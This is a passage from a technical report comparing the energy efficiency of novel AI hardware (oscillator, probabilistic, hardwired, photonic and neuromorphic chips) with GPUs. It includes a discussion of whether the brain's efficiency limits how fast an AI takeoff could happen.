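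Unconventional AI, a start-up founded by Naveen Rao, the former head of AI at Databricks, proposes to compute with coupled oscillators. Linked oscillators pull on each other's timing, like pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Training adjusts the strength of the links and each oscillator's natural frequency so that the group turns random noise into an image.

The company released its first models, Un-0, in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) describes six versions with 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators, trained on two collections of small images. Un-0 matches the image quality that leading conventional methods had when they first appeared, which is a lower standard than the best models of 2026.

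All of these oscillators are simulated on ordinary computers. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* reports that the company had not built a chip and gave no date for commercial hardware. Rao hopes for a thousandfold reduction in power, but no measurement supports that figure yet. Un-0 shows that a network of oscillators can generate images, but not how much energy a physical version would use or whether it could handle language.

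Extropic, another start-up, builds probabilistic circuits. Their basic element, the p-bit, flips randomly between 0 and 1, and its neighbours influence how much time it spends in each state. Very low voltages make transistors noisy, which is a fault in a digital chip but a ready source of randomness here. Extropic has announced a chip called Z1, and its *Z1T* (2026) claims energy savings of over 100 times compared with GPUs for language models designed for the chip.

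Two features of the design will probably limit that gain. Z1 produces ordinary numbers by averaging many random readings, and halving the error of an average takes four times as many readings. Each p-bit connects to only 16 others, while a number in an ordinary language model depends on thousands of others. Extropic therefore uses specially designed sparse models and divides the work between Z1 and GPUs, so the GPUs' energy use limits the total saving.

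### Digital chips that move less data

Digital chips can also avoid moving weights, without analog noise. The most efficient design in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison is digital and puts arithmetic circuits inside SRAM, the fast memory already used on processors. It reaches 63 × 10^12 operations per joule with 8-bit numbers, eight times Rubin's peak. But SRAM takes up so much space that Llama 3.1 8B would need about 570 square centimetres of it, and the efficiency figure leaves out the energy needed to reload weights if they don't fit.

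Another option is to put small processors inside ordinary memory chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) reports that the company UPMEM claimed a 20-fold efficiency gain from this. When researchers evaluated the real hardware, it used 11–20% less energy on some database operations and 58% more on others. Those aren't AI workloads, but the results suggest that moving data more efficiently may not make the whole system more efficient.

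The most extreme approach is to build a model's weights into the chip's wiring. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, did this with Llama 3.1 8B in its HC1 chip. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that HC1 produces 16,960 tokens per second while drawing about 200 watts, or about 85 tokens per joule. AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas.

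HC1 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule while running a real language model, counting two operations per weight. That equals the H100's theoretical 16-bit peak, which GPUs seldom approach. If 40% of a site's power reached such chips, the site would perform about 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, roughly 12 times what Ostrovsky's figures imply for a typical chatbot reply. The real gain is smaller because Ostrovsky's figures include energy used to develop the model.

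Taalas's own comparison is more favorable, claiming 73 times the speed of an Nvidia H200 at a tenth of the power, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026). That would mean 730 times as many tokens per joule. But the speed is for a single user, and a GPU can serve many users at once with little extra energy for fetching weights.

In return, HC1 can run only one model, which developers can adjust with LoRA but can't replace. Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in about two months, and leading developers release new models every few months. DeepSeek R1 would need 84 chips of HC1's capacity, each with different wiring. Fixed chips suit a developer who wants to run millions of copies of one finished model, but during a fast takeoff that model would soon be out of date.

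### A range for language models

The gain for a whole data centre depends on how much of its energy the new hardware affects. Suppose the weight layers and attention each use half of a GPU's energy. This is a rough assumption, since the split depends on the model, the batch size and the length of the conversation. Epoch AI's breakdown adds 0.74 watts for servers and networks to each watt the GPUs draw, and cooling grows in proportion to the total. The gains over a present site are then:

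| Improvement | Gain for the accelerators | Gain for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Weight layers 10x better, attention unchanged | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| Weight layers and attention both 10x better | 10x | 2.1x |
| Accelerators 100x better, servers and networks 5x better | 100x | about 11x |

A tenfold improvement in the weight layers is optimistic for a site that batches heavily, because the best measured analog chips only roughly match Rubin there. Large language models could therefore plausibly produce 1.3 to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt, but the lower end is much more likely unless the whole system changes. The University of Cambridge estimates that brain-inspired hardware could use up to 70% less energy, a gain of up to 3.3 times. Small models with short conversations and very fast replies could gain more, since GPUs are least efficient at that kind of work.

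Even these gains apply only to running models, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If hardware twice as energy-efficient as GPUs did that half and GPUs did the rest, the same power supply would support only about a third more computation overall.

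## Computing with light

AI hardware can use light to carry data between electronic chips, through optical links and switches, or to do the arithmetic itself, in photonic processors. Data centres already rely on optical links, and better ones would save a modest amount of energy. Photonic processors are much less mature. Their developers project that they will cut energy use by a factor of 30 to 100, but the most complete one so far performs fewer operations per joule than an H100.

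News reports often confuse computing with light and using light to connect electronic chips. For example, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that does its arithmetic on ordinary electronic chips and uses light only to connect them.

### Multiplying with light

The simplest way to multiply with light is to dim it. Microsoft's analog optical computer, which Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues describe in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (2025), works this way. The brightness of a tiny LED represents an input, and a pixel that lets through part of the light represents a weight. Lenses spread each LED's light across a row of pixels and gather the light from each column onto one detector, which adds up the products. If two LEDs have brightness 0.4 and 0.8, and their pixels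 let through a half and a quarter of the light, the detector receives:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

Brightness can't be negative, so the machine handles positive and negative weights with separate sets of pixels and subtracts one result from the other.

Other designs use interference. A component called a Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. Where the peaks of the two waves line up they reinforce each other, and where a peak meets a trough they cancel. The height of the wave at one of the exits is:

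output = input × cos(φ/2)

Here φ is the delay expressed as an angle, where 360° is one full wave. A delay of 120° multiplies the input by 0.5, and a delay of 240° multiplies it by −0.5. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a list of inputs by a matrix in one pass.

Computing with interference requires precise light paths, because an error of a fraction of a wavelength changes the answer. The wavelength is typically about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, and small temperature changes can shift a path by that much. LED light avoids this problem. Kalinin and colleagues note that the paths in their system have to match only on the scale of the signal, which changes about two billion times a second. Light travels about 15 centimetres between changes.

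### Why larger matrices use less energy per operation

Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N-by-N matrix takes N² multiplications and about as many additions, but only N numbers go in and N come out. Passing through one more pixel or interferometer costs the light very little, so most of the energy goes into producing the inputs and reading the outputs:

energy per operation ≈ (energy per input + energy per output) / 2N

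Doubling the width of the matrix therefore halves the energy per operation, as long as the weights stay in place and the light doesn't become too faint.

Each input needs a converter and a modulator, which encodes the number in the light. Each output needs a detector, an amplifier and another converter. The lasers have to make up for light lost along the way, and control circuits have to keep the components calibrated. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls such overheads a "system tax". Published efficiencies for photonic chips differ by orders of magnitude, and the paper attributes much of the spread to whether researchers counted the lasers, converters and calibration.

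Memory also stays electronic, so a photonic processor has to fetch its weights from ordinary memory chips, and each fetch takes as much energy as it would for a GPU. *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), by the American photonics company Lightmatter, calls scalable memory an unresolved challenge.

Light is also poorly suited to the steps between matrix multiplications, where a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without those functions, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Light beams normally pass through each other unaffected, so most designs turn the signal back into electricity after each layer and use energy on the conversions each time.

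### Photon noise, precision and size

If a detector receives n photons on average, its count will typically be off by about √n. Distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, therefore takes about 65,000 photons per output. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, those photons carry 0.0084 picojoules. If the matrix is 128 wide, each output takes 256 operations, so the light needs only 0.00003 picojoules per operation. Rubin uses about 0.13 picojoules per 8-bit operation, or 4,000 times as much.

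Kalinin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that used less than one photon per multiplication. This is possible because the detector only has to measure the sum of the products accurately, so each product can contribute very little light.

Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many photons. A full 16-bit output needs about four billion photons, or 2.1 picojoules per operation in the same matrix, which is more than three times what Rubin uses at 16 bits. Photon noise is therefore no obstacle to the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers now prefer, but it makes exact high-precision arithmetic use too much energy to be competitive.

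Size is a harder limit for most models. Optical components can't shrink much below the wavelength of light, which is about 30 times the spacing of today's transistors. Physics World reports that one of Lightmatter's 128-by-128 cores measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres. That is 47 weights per square millimetre, compared with 4.8 million in IBM and Micron's stacked flash. Lightmatter's team thinks a 512-by-512 array would fit on one piece of silicon, but it would hold only 262,144 weights.

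### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's processor, described in *Nature* in 2025, has the strongest record on real neural networks. It combines four photonic cores with electronic control chips in a single package. Without retraining, it ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a system that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital hardware. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also covers image segmentation and a small text generator trained on Shakespeare.

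The processor performs 65.5 × 10^12 operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule, about 60% of the H100's 16-bit peak and half of Rubin's. This figure covers only the processor, and each server also contains two conventional Intel processors.

The numbers use a 16-bit block format, in which a group of values shares one scale factor, so the optics don't have to carry all 16 bits. Each output receives about 50 million photons, enough for only roughly 13 bits of precision even if none are lost.

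Electronics also limits the speed. Light crosses a core in 200 picoseconds, but 65.5 × 10^12 operations per second means each core starts a new multiplication only every two nanoseconds. If the power used per input and output stayed the same, a 512-wide array would reach about 3.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, or twice Rubin's 16-bit peak. This estimate is optimistic, because light has to cross more components in a larger array and some of the power goes to holding the weights.

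Fetching weights from memory would reduce this gain. The four cores hold 65,536 weights in total, so running Llama 3.1 8B would require either about 120,000 of these processors or constantly reloading the weights. Fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 80 picojoules. The processor would have to apply each fetched weight to 33 inputs before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetch.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

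Microsoft's machine avoids most of the conversions by keeping the signal analog throughout a calculation. After the light reaches the detectors, analog circuits apply the nonlinear function and send the result back to the LEDs. The signal goes round this loop about once every 20 nanoseconds until it stops changing. Each round pulls the signal back towards the same answer, which corrects some of the noise.

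This suits equilibrium models, a type of neural network that applies the same layer repeatedly until its output settles. The prototype has 16 LEDs and 16 detectors, so it can hold 256 weights at 9-bit precision. Kalinin and colleagues extended this to 4,096 weights by running 16 small models in turn. The prototype classified small images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images. However, ordinary digital layers before and after the optics held about 12,700 weights, roughly 50 times as many as the optics held in the 256-weight version.

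The widely reported 100-fold efficiency gain is a projection for an unbuilt machine. It would have 25 optical modules holding 100 million weights and perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second at 8-bit precision on 800 watts, or 5 × 10^14 per joule. Kalinin and colleagues compare this with 4.5 × 10^12 per joule for an H100. The advantage falls to 66-fold against Rubin's peak 8-bit performance.

To reach that speed, the machine would need 390,000 times as many weights as the prototype and a loop 40 times as fast, which together would make it about 16 million times as fast. The module count also assumes that each module can handle positive and negative weights together, which the prototype can't. Even if all of this worked, the machine's efficiency would be below 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, the middle estimate of what ordinary digital chips could eventually achieve at 8 bits. Optical computing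 could reach such efficiencies sooner than digital chips, but this design wouldn't raise the maximum efficiency that hardware could eventually reach.

Large language models fit the design badly. Kalinin and colleagues envisage models of up to 2 billion weights, using as many as 1,000 modules. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and would need about 168,000 modules, even if each module handled both positive and negative weights.

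### Q.ANT's claims and trials

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, is closest to selling photonic processors for data centres. All About Circuits reports that in the company's own tests, its processor used up to 30 times less energy than a GPU, with 99.7% accuracy, on tasks such as image segmentation and time-series analysis. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, a company announcement from June 2026, describes the 30-fold gain more narrowly, as a target for matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level", which leaves out the rest of the computer.

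The main outside trial is at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. According to Photonics Online's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026), Q.ANT's second-generation processors used six times less energy there on typical workloads than its first generation. This doesn't show how much energy they save over a GPU. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 30-fold claim. If the first generation already used 30 times less energy than a GPU, the second should use 180 times less, yet Q.ANT's target in June was still 30.

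In November 2026, Q.ANT demonstrated its newest processor, the NPU Gen 2+, running part of a language model beside an AMD GPU. The photonic chip performed a Fourier transform in place of an attention layer, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence into waves of different frequencies. Each output depends on every input, so the transform can mix information between tokens somewhat as attention does. But it always mixes them in the same pattern, while attention weights earlier tokens by their relevance to the text at hand.

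Some of the saving would therefore come from using a simpler model, which a GPU could also run. For 1,024 tokens, the standard digital method of computing a Fourier transform takes roughly 10,000 steps for each feature of the text, while pairing every token with every other takes about a million. A fair test would run the same Fourier-based model with and without the photonic chip. Q.ANT's announcement includes no energy measurement. The company plans to sell commercial systems in the second half of 2027.

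A pilot with the German cloud company IONOS may produce better evidence. Elektronikpraxis' *Q.ANT und Ionos starten Pilotprogramm für photonisches Rechnen* (2026) says the pilot is meant to find out which AI applications benefit at all.

Research prototypes don't yet fill the gap. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a photonic system that multiplies matrices at adjustable precision. In simulations with 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the system needed more than 100 photonic cores to beat the energy efficiency of Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021.

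| Hardware | Task | Precision | Energy result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | ResNet, BERT, Atari | 16-bit blocks | 0.6x the H100's peak | Processor, measured |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Small images, curve fitting | 9-bit weights | 111x the H100 at 8 bits | Future machine, projected |
| LightMat-HP, 2026 | Matrix multiplication | Adjustable | Equal to an RTX 3060 | About 100 cores, simulated |
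| Q.ANT Gen 2, 2026 | Image generation, time series | Not stated | 30x classical processors | Photonic circuit, target |
| Q.ANT Gen 2+, 2026 | Fourier layer in a language model | Not stated | None published | – |

*Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review of processors that compute with light waves, treats it as an open question whether programmable versions can beat digital hardware when both are measured as whole systems.

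### Optical links and switches

When Lightmatter introduced its photonic processor, it said the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips". Its main commercial product is a photonic link. A copper wire loses more of its signal as it gets longer or carries data faster, and the circuits at each end use energy to compensate. An optical fibre loses very little over the length of a data centre, so most of the energy goes to converting between electricity and light at each end. Long connections already use fibre, so the remaining savings come from moving the conversion closer to the chip, which shortens the copper wire between them.

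Optical switches offer a second saving because they redirect light without converting it to electrical signals and back. Electronic switches need that conversion to read where each packet of data is going. Optical switches can't read destinations, so operators have to set up each path in advance. This works for large AI jobs with predictable traffic, but optical switches can't replace every electronic switch. Google's optical switches use mirrors and have 136 ports, according to Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*. The chip-based prototype from the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum has only eight, though it loses less light than its rivals.

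The direct saving is small because networking uses little of the power. In Epoch AI's breakdown, network switches and management machines account for about 12% of the computing equipment's power. Halving that would let a site do 6% more computation per megawatt. Communication power also includes the links inside servers and the circuits that drive them. If all communication takes a fifth of the equipment's power, and optics cuts this by two-thirds, the gain is 15%.

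Faster links can also reduce the time GPUs spend waiting for data from other chips. If GPUs spend a fifth of their time waiting, while drawing nearly full power, halving the wait would raise output by another 11%, for a total gain of about 28%.

The Peking University system suggests that the benefit could sometimes be much larger. Its researchers reported in the peer-reviewed *National Science Review* that optical links and specially designed algorithms made AI inference over 100 times faster, with a ninth of the usual computing resources. However, the system's electronic chips were field-programmable gate arrays, reconfigurable chips that are much less common in AI data centres than GPUs. Faster links don't reduce the number of operations a model needs, so the algorithms probably explain part of the gain. Zhang reports no energy figure.

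### The gain for a whole site

Photonic arithmetic runs into the same limit as analog arithmetic. The estimates below again assume that arithmetic uses half of a GPU's energy and that cooling shrinks with the computing equipment's power:

| Improvement | Gain for the site |
|---|---|
| Better optical links and switches | 1.06–1.3x |
| Arithmetic 30x better, links unchanged | 1.4x |
| Arithmetic 30x better, with better links | 1.5–1.9x |
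| Accelerators 66x better, servers and links unchanged | 2.3x |

The second and third rows assume that Q.ANT meets its target and that the gain applies to every multiplication in the model, which no trial has come close to showing. The last row assumes that Microsoft's projected machine replaces GPUs entirely. A reasonable range for the gain from light is therefore 1.05 to 2 times as much computation per megawatt. Over the next few years, the gain will probably be below 1.3 times, with almost all of it coming from links. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, even a twofold gain equals only about two years of progress.

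## The brain's efficiency and chips modelled on it

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of what one Rubin chip draws at full power. Nobody knows how much computation the brain does, so its low power use doesn't prove that AI hardware could become thousands of times more efficient, though people often take it as proof. On a middle estimate, the brain does only about three times as many operations per joule as Rubin does at its 4-bit peak. Chips modelled on the brain can use about half as much energy as a small GPU when running a small language model for one user, but that advantage shrinks or disappears when a GPU serves many users at once.

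### How much computation the brain does

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a widely used estimate, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that adds up the operations a computer would need to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks, which comes to 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Another method starts with a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

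Dividing 10^15 by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, prefers a central estimate of 10^16 and assumes that AI chips achieve about 10^12 FLOP/J on real workloads. The brain's lead depends heavily on both choices:

| Brain's operations per second | Brain's FLOP/J | Compared with Rubin's 4-bit peak | Compared with 10^12 FLOP/J in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
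| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.03x | 0.5x |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 3x | 50x |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 33x | 500x |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 330x | 5,000x |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, Rubin is already 30 times as efficient as the brain. At the top, the brain is slightly more efficient than ordinary 4-bit chips could ever be, according to the middle estimate of their limit.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough for a computer running the right software to match the brain, not how much the brain itself does. A better program might need far less. The estimates also assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, which real chips often lack.

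The 20-watt figure also overstates the brain's efficiency relative to a data centre. A data centre's power use includes cooling and power supply, but the 20 watts excludes the heart, lungs and gut, which cool and feed the brain. The whole body uses about 100 watts.

### Energy per task and per lifetime

The result is different when energy is compared per finished task. A person who spends five minutes answering a 100-word message uses about 6,000 joules of brain energy, while Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot uses 2,200 joules per reply. This comparison only makes sense for tasks that the chatbot does as well as a person.

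For learning, the energy comparison looks much worse for machines. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. A training run of 10^26 operations at 10^12 FLOP/J uses 28 million kilowatt-hours, about 5,300 times as much. But a developer can copy the trained model. Dividing the training energy among a million copies gives 28 kilowatt-hours per copy, which is less than a person's brain uses in two months.

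Much of the gap in learning comes from software. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, a programmer who specialises in graphics chips and deep learning, roughly estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, while GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. A chip that used less energy per operation wouldn't reduce the amount of text a model needs.

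### The dispute over the brain's limits

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the best that conventional hardware can do, and that this makes a very fast takeoff unlikely. On this view, AI hardware that matches the brain will have used up most of the possible gains. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain, and AI might make those improvements quickly.

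Cannell is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI will probably cause human extinction. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the disputed scenario as AI going from the ability of a single human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Yudkowsky had written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows.

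The two positions differ mainly because they assume different efficiency ceilings. Forethought's ceiling, based on the Landauer limit, is 600,000 times the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. The middle estimate of the ceiling for ordinary 4-bit chips is 94 times the brain's efficiency, which is close to Cannell's view that one or two orders of magnitude remain.

The brain can be well optimised and still be far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. The physicist David Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, because the brain uses so much (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). The physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

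#### Energy per synaptic event

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Cannell counts about 2 × 10^14 of them, each active once every two seconds on average, for a total of 10^14 synaptic events per second. Each event is equivalent to roughly one multiplication, or at most a handful. If the brain spends 10 watts on computation, it uses about 10^-13 joules per event.

Cannell's minimum is about a hundredth of that. A synapse is an analog device that represents a number by how much charge flows, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many charged particles. For 8 bits, that is about 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. Moving that many at the lowest useful voltage takes about 10^-15 joules.

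Critics reply that a computer doesn't have to represent numbers this way. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, points out that two 8-bit numbers contain only 16 bits. Erasing 16 bits takes about 1/20,000 of Cannell's minimum energy. Another critic, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, doubts that a synapse can be near any limit when it releases about 10,000 molecules for each signal and then has to pump them back.

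DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, but a real multiplier also has to handle intermediate results and charge its wires. The middle estimate for ordinary chips at 8 bits is 8 × 10^-16 joules per operation, almost the same as Cannell's minimum. Cannell's figure is therefore reasonable for conventional hardware, but it isn't a physical limit. It also assumes 8-bit precision. The synapse measurements Cannell cites average about 5 bits, which would make the minimum 64 times lower.

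#### Wires

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, each of which must release heat to copy a bit to the next. In this model, sending a bit one millimetre takes at least 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules). The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring that carries roughly ten bits per second, so its signals would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

This was the weakest part of the argument. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the results of a prize that Cannell and two others funded for the best technical criticism. One of the winners, Steven Byrnes, explained that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at once, so the signal isn't copied along it. Another entry calculated the losses in a real 100-metre coaxial cable. With one watt of signal, the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second and lose 0.9 watts as heat, or about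 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is far below Cannell's minimum.

The contest's organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical and judged the tile model probably invalid. However, a thick coaxial cable doesn't fit inside a chip, and a chip wire with today's capacitance, running at 0.7 volts, does use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's number describes present wires well, but it doesn't account for the energy engineers could save by lowering the voltage.

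#### Reliability

Cannell assumes that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, roughly 40 kT, and that the computer turns all of it into heat. DaemonicSigil objects that a circuit can recover most of that energy. Cannell agrees that this is possible in principle but says his claim covers only conventional computers. The best evidence so far favours Cannell for the near term, since Vaire's reversible adder saved only 29% of the energy.

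#### Software and scale

Software might still become more efficient even if hardware could not. Cannell argues that the brain's algorithms, like its hardware, are hard to beat. People recognise a complicated scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, and each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes no more than about a hundred steps. Image-recognition networks also develop features like those in the visual cortex. But this evidence is mostly about vision, and a critic replied that it has little bearing on general reasoning. Cannell concedes that the software argument is "softer and less quantitative". Dally's estimate that AI software became over a thousand times more efficient between 2012 and 2024 also suggests that early programs, at least, were far from any limit.

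Developers can also make up for inefficient hardware by using more of it. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that birds fly further per calorie than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes are faster and burn cheap fuel. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized AI would need about a kilowatt, which costs $700 a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $14,000 a year. Cannell accepts that energy isn't a tight constraint on the first human-level AI, but thinks it would be for superintelligence.

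Events since then partly support both sides. In 2023 Cannell wrote that a data centre with a million GPUs would need about a gigawatt, and that Nvidia couldn't supply the GPUs without growing about tenfold. By late November 2026, Oracle's Abilene site had the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. Developers reached that scale without brain-like efficiency, as the critics expected. But this took more than three years, which fits Cannell's view that adding hardware is too slow for a takeoff lasting days.

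Cannell's argument is therefore good evidence against a very fast takeoff in which AI quickly designs conventional chips thousands of times more energy-efficient than the brain. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff that relies on better software or on chips that already exist.

### How neuromorphic chips work

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's ways of saving energy. Most use spiking neurons, each of which keeps a running total. When a neuron receives a spike from another neuron, it adds the weight of the connection between them to its total. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires, which means it sends out its own spike and resets the total. If the threshold is 1, for example, two spikes through connections with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 bring the total to 0.9, so the neuron doesn't fire. If a third spike then adds 0.3, the total reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires.

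Spiking chips can save energy in several ways. A spike is either present or absent, so the chip adds a weight instead of multiplying it by an input. Neurons that don't spike cause no further work, so the chip's activity depends on how much its input changes. Each neuron's weights are also stored in memory beside it, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory chips.

A fixed camera is an ideal input because most of the picture stays the same from one moment to the next. If only 5% of the neurons fire, the chip does about a twentieth of the work. The energy saving is smaller because the chip also uses power to keep its memory and clocks running.

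Designs differ in how closely they follow the brain. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores that simulate neurons, which can send numbers as well as simple spikes. The Hala Point system combines 1,152 of these chips. Combining chips makes room for a larger model but doesn't reduce the energy per token. SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden and Manchester, uses many small general-purpose processors that exchange brief messages. IBM's NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but it keeps memory and arithmetic together on the chip.

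### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. Nearly all of the model's weights are −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale factor, so the chip can replace multiplication with addition and subtraction. The model summarises earlier text in a fixed amount of memory instead of using attention, so the energy per new token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

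Abreu and colleagues ran one block of the model on a single chip and estimated the whole model's performance from preliminary tests, including some on a 32-chip system. They estimated that the whole model would use 0.405 joules per generated token. Two slightly larger conventional models used 0.72 to 1.2 joules per token on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. On an H100, a conventional model the same size as the adapted model used at least 5.5 joules per token, and the adapted model used about 10.

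The H100 does badly here because it served only one user. When it ran the adapted model on a 16,000-token prompt, many tokens shared each read of the weights, and it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. Loihi 2 therefore used about four times as much energy as the H100 on the prompt, whereas it had used 1/24 as much in the earlier comparison on the same model.

Serving several users at once has a similar effect. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured an H200 running a model with about a billion weights for 16 users. It used 0.72 joules per token when each reply was 512 tokens long, including the energy for reading a 4,000-token prompt. Per weight, that is about a third less than the estimate for Loihi 2, and data centres often use much larger batches. The Loihi 2 model also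 scored lower on standard language tests, averaging about 40%, while one of the Jetson models averaged 51%.

NorthPole has run much larger models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a rack of 288 cards that performs 1.15 × 10^17 4-bit operations per second on 30 kilowatts. That is 3.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, about a quarter of a Rubin chip's peak, although the NorthPole figure is for a whole rack.

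The rack runs three copies of a model with 8 billion weights and gives each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 per second. It uses one joule per token if each copy serves 28 users, or three joules if 28 users are split across the three copies.

At almost the same speed, CoreWeave's Rubin rack used 14 joules per token for DeepSeek R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. Scaled to 8 billion weights, that is also about three joules. NorthPole therefore uses anywhere from a third of Rubin's energy to about the same amount, at a speed where GPUs are inefficient. This comparison is rough because the models and the lengths of text differ. NorthPole's main drawback is its size, since a rack holds only one model with 70 billion weights.

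Spiking models have produced mixed results. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that a spiking model with 194 million weights used about three times as much energy per token as a similar-sized GPT-2 on the same GPU. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports that a later model running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) used less than a seventh of the energy that an Nvidia RTX 5090 used. But the GPU used 32-bit numbers and the FPGA used integer arithmetic, so some of the gain came from lower precision. The power sensors in the two devices also weren't calibrated against each other.

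| Hardware | Model size | Joules per token | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, estimated | 370 million | 0.41 | 0.72–1.2 on a Jetson, one user |
| NorthPole rack | 8 billion | 1–3 | About 3 on Rubin, scaled by model size |
| SymbolicLight V1 on a GPU | 194 million | 2.8 | 0.9 for GPT-2 on the same GPU |
| SymbolicLight V2 on a programmable chip | Same model on both devices | 0.055 | 0.40 on an RTX 5090 at 32 bits |

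### Why dense models leave little to skip

A neuromorphic chip running a standard language model can rarely skip computation. Each new token changes the inputs to every layer, and the functions between layers rarely output exact zeros, so the chip has to use almost every weight for every token.

Making a model spike solves only part of this problem. In SymbolicLight V1, only two of the main types of matrix multiplication take spikes as input, and the rest take ordinary numbers. If a third of a model's arithmetic took spikes as input, skipping all of it would make the model's arithmetic at most 1.5 times as efficient.

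On a GPU, skipping arithmetic may save little energy. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) calculates the energy per token from the bytes a GPU reads and the time it takes, and tests the calculation on three dense models. To save much energy, a sparse model would also have to avoid reading the weights it doesn't use.

Batching makes it harder to avoid reading the weights of inactive neurons. Suppose each neuron is active for only 5% of tokens. With one user, the chip can leave 95% of the neurons' weights unread. With 100 users whose tokens activate neurons independently, the chance that none of them activates a given neuron is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The chip must then read almost all the weights, although it can still skip most of the arithmetic.

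Sparse models could gain much more on hardware that keeps its weights beside the arithmetic circuits, because reading a weight would then cost little. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explores this with models that refine a whole block of tokens at once. It estimates the energy of the main matrix multiplications with a simple formula:

energy per token = operations × energy per operation + bits moved × energy per bit

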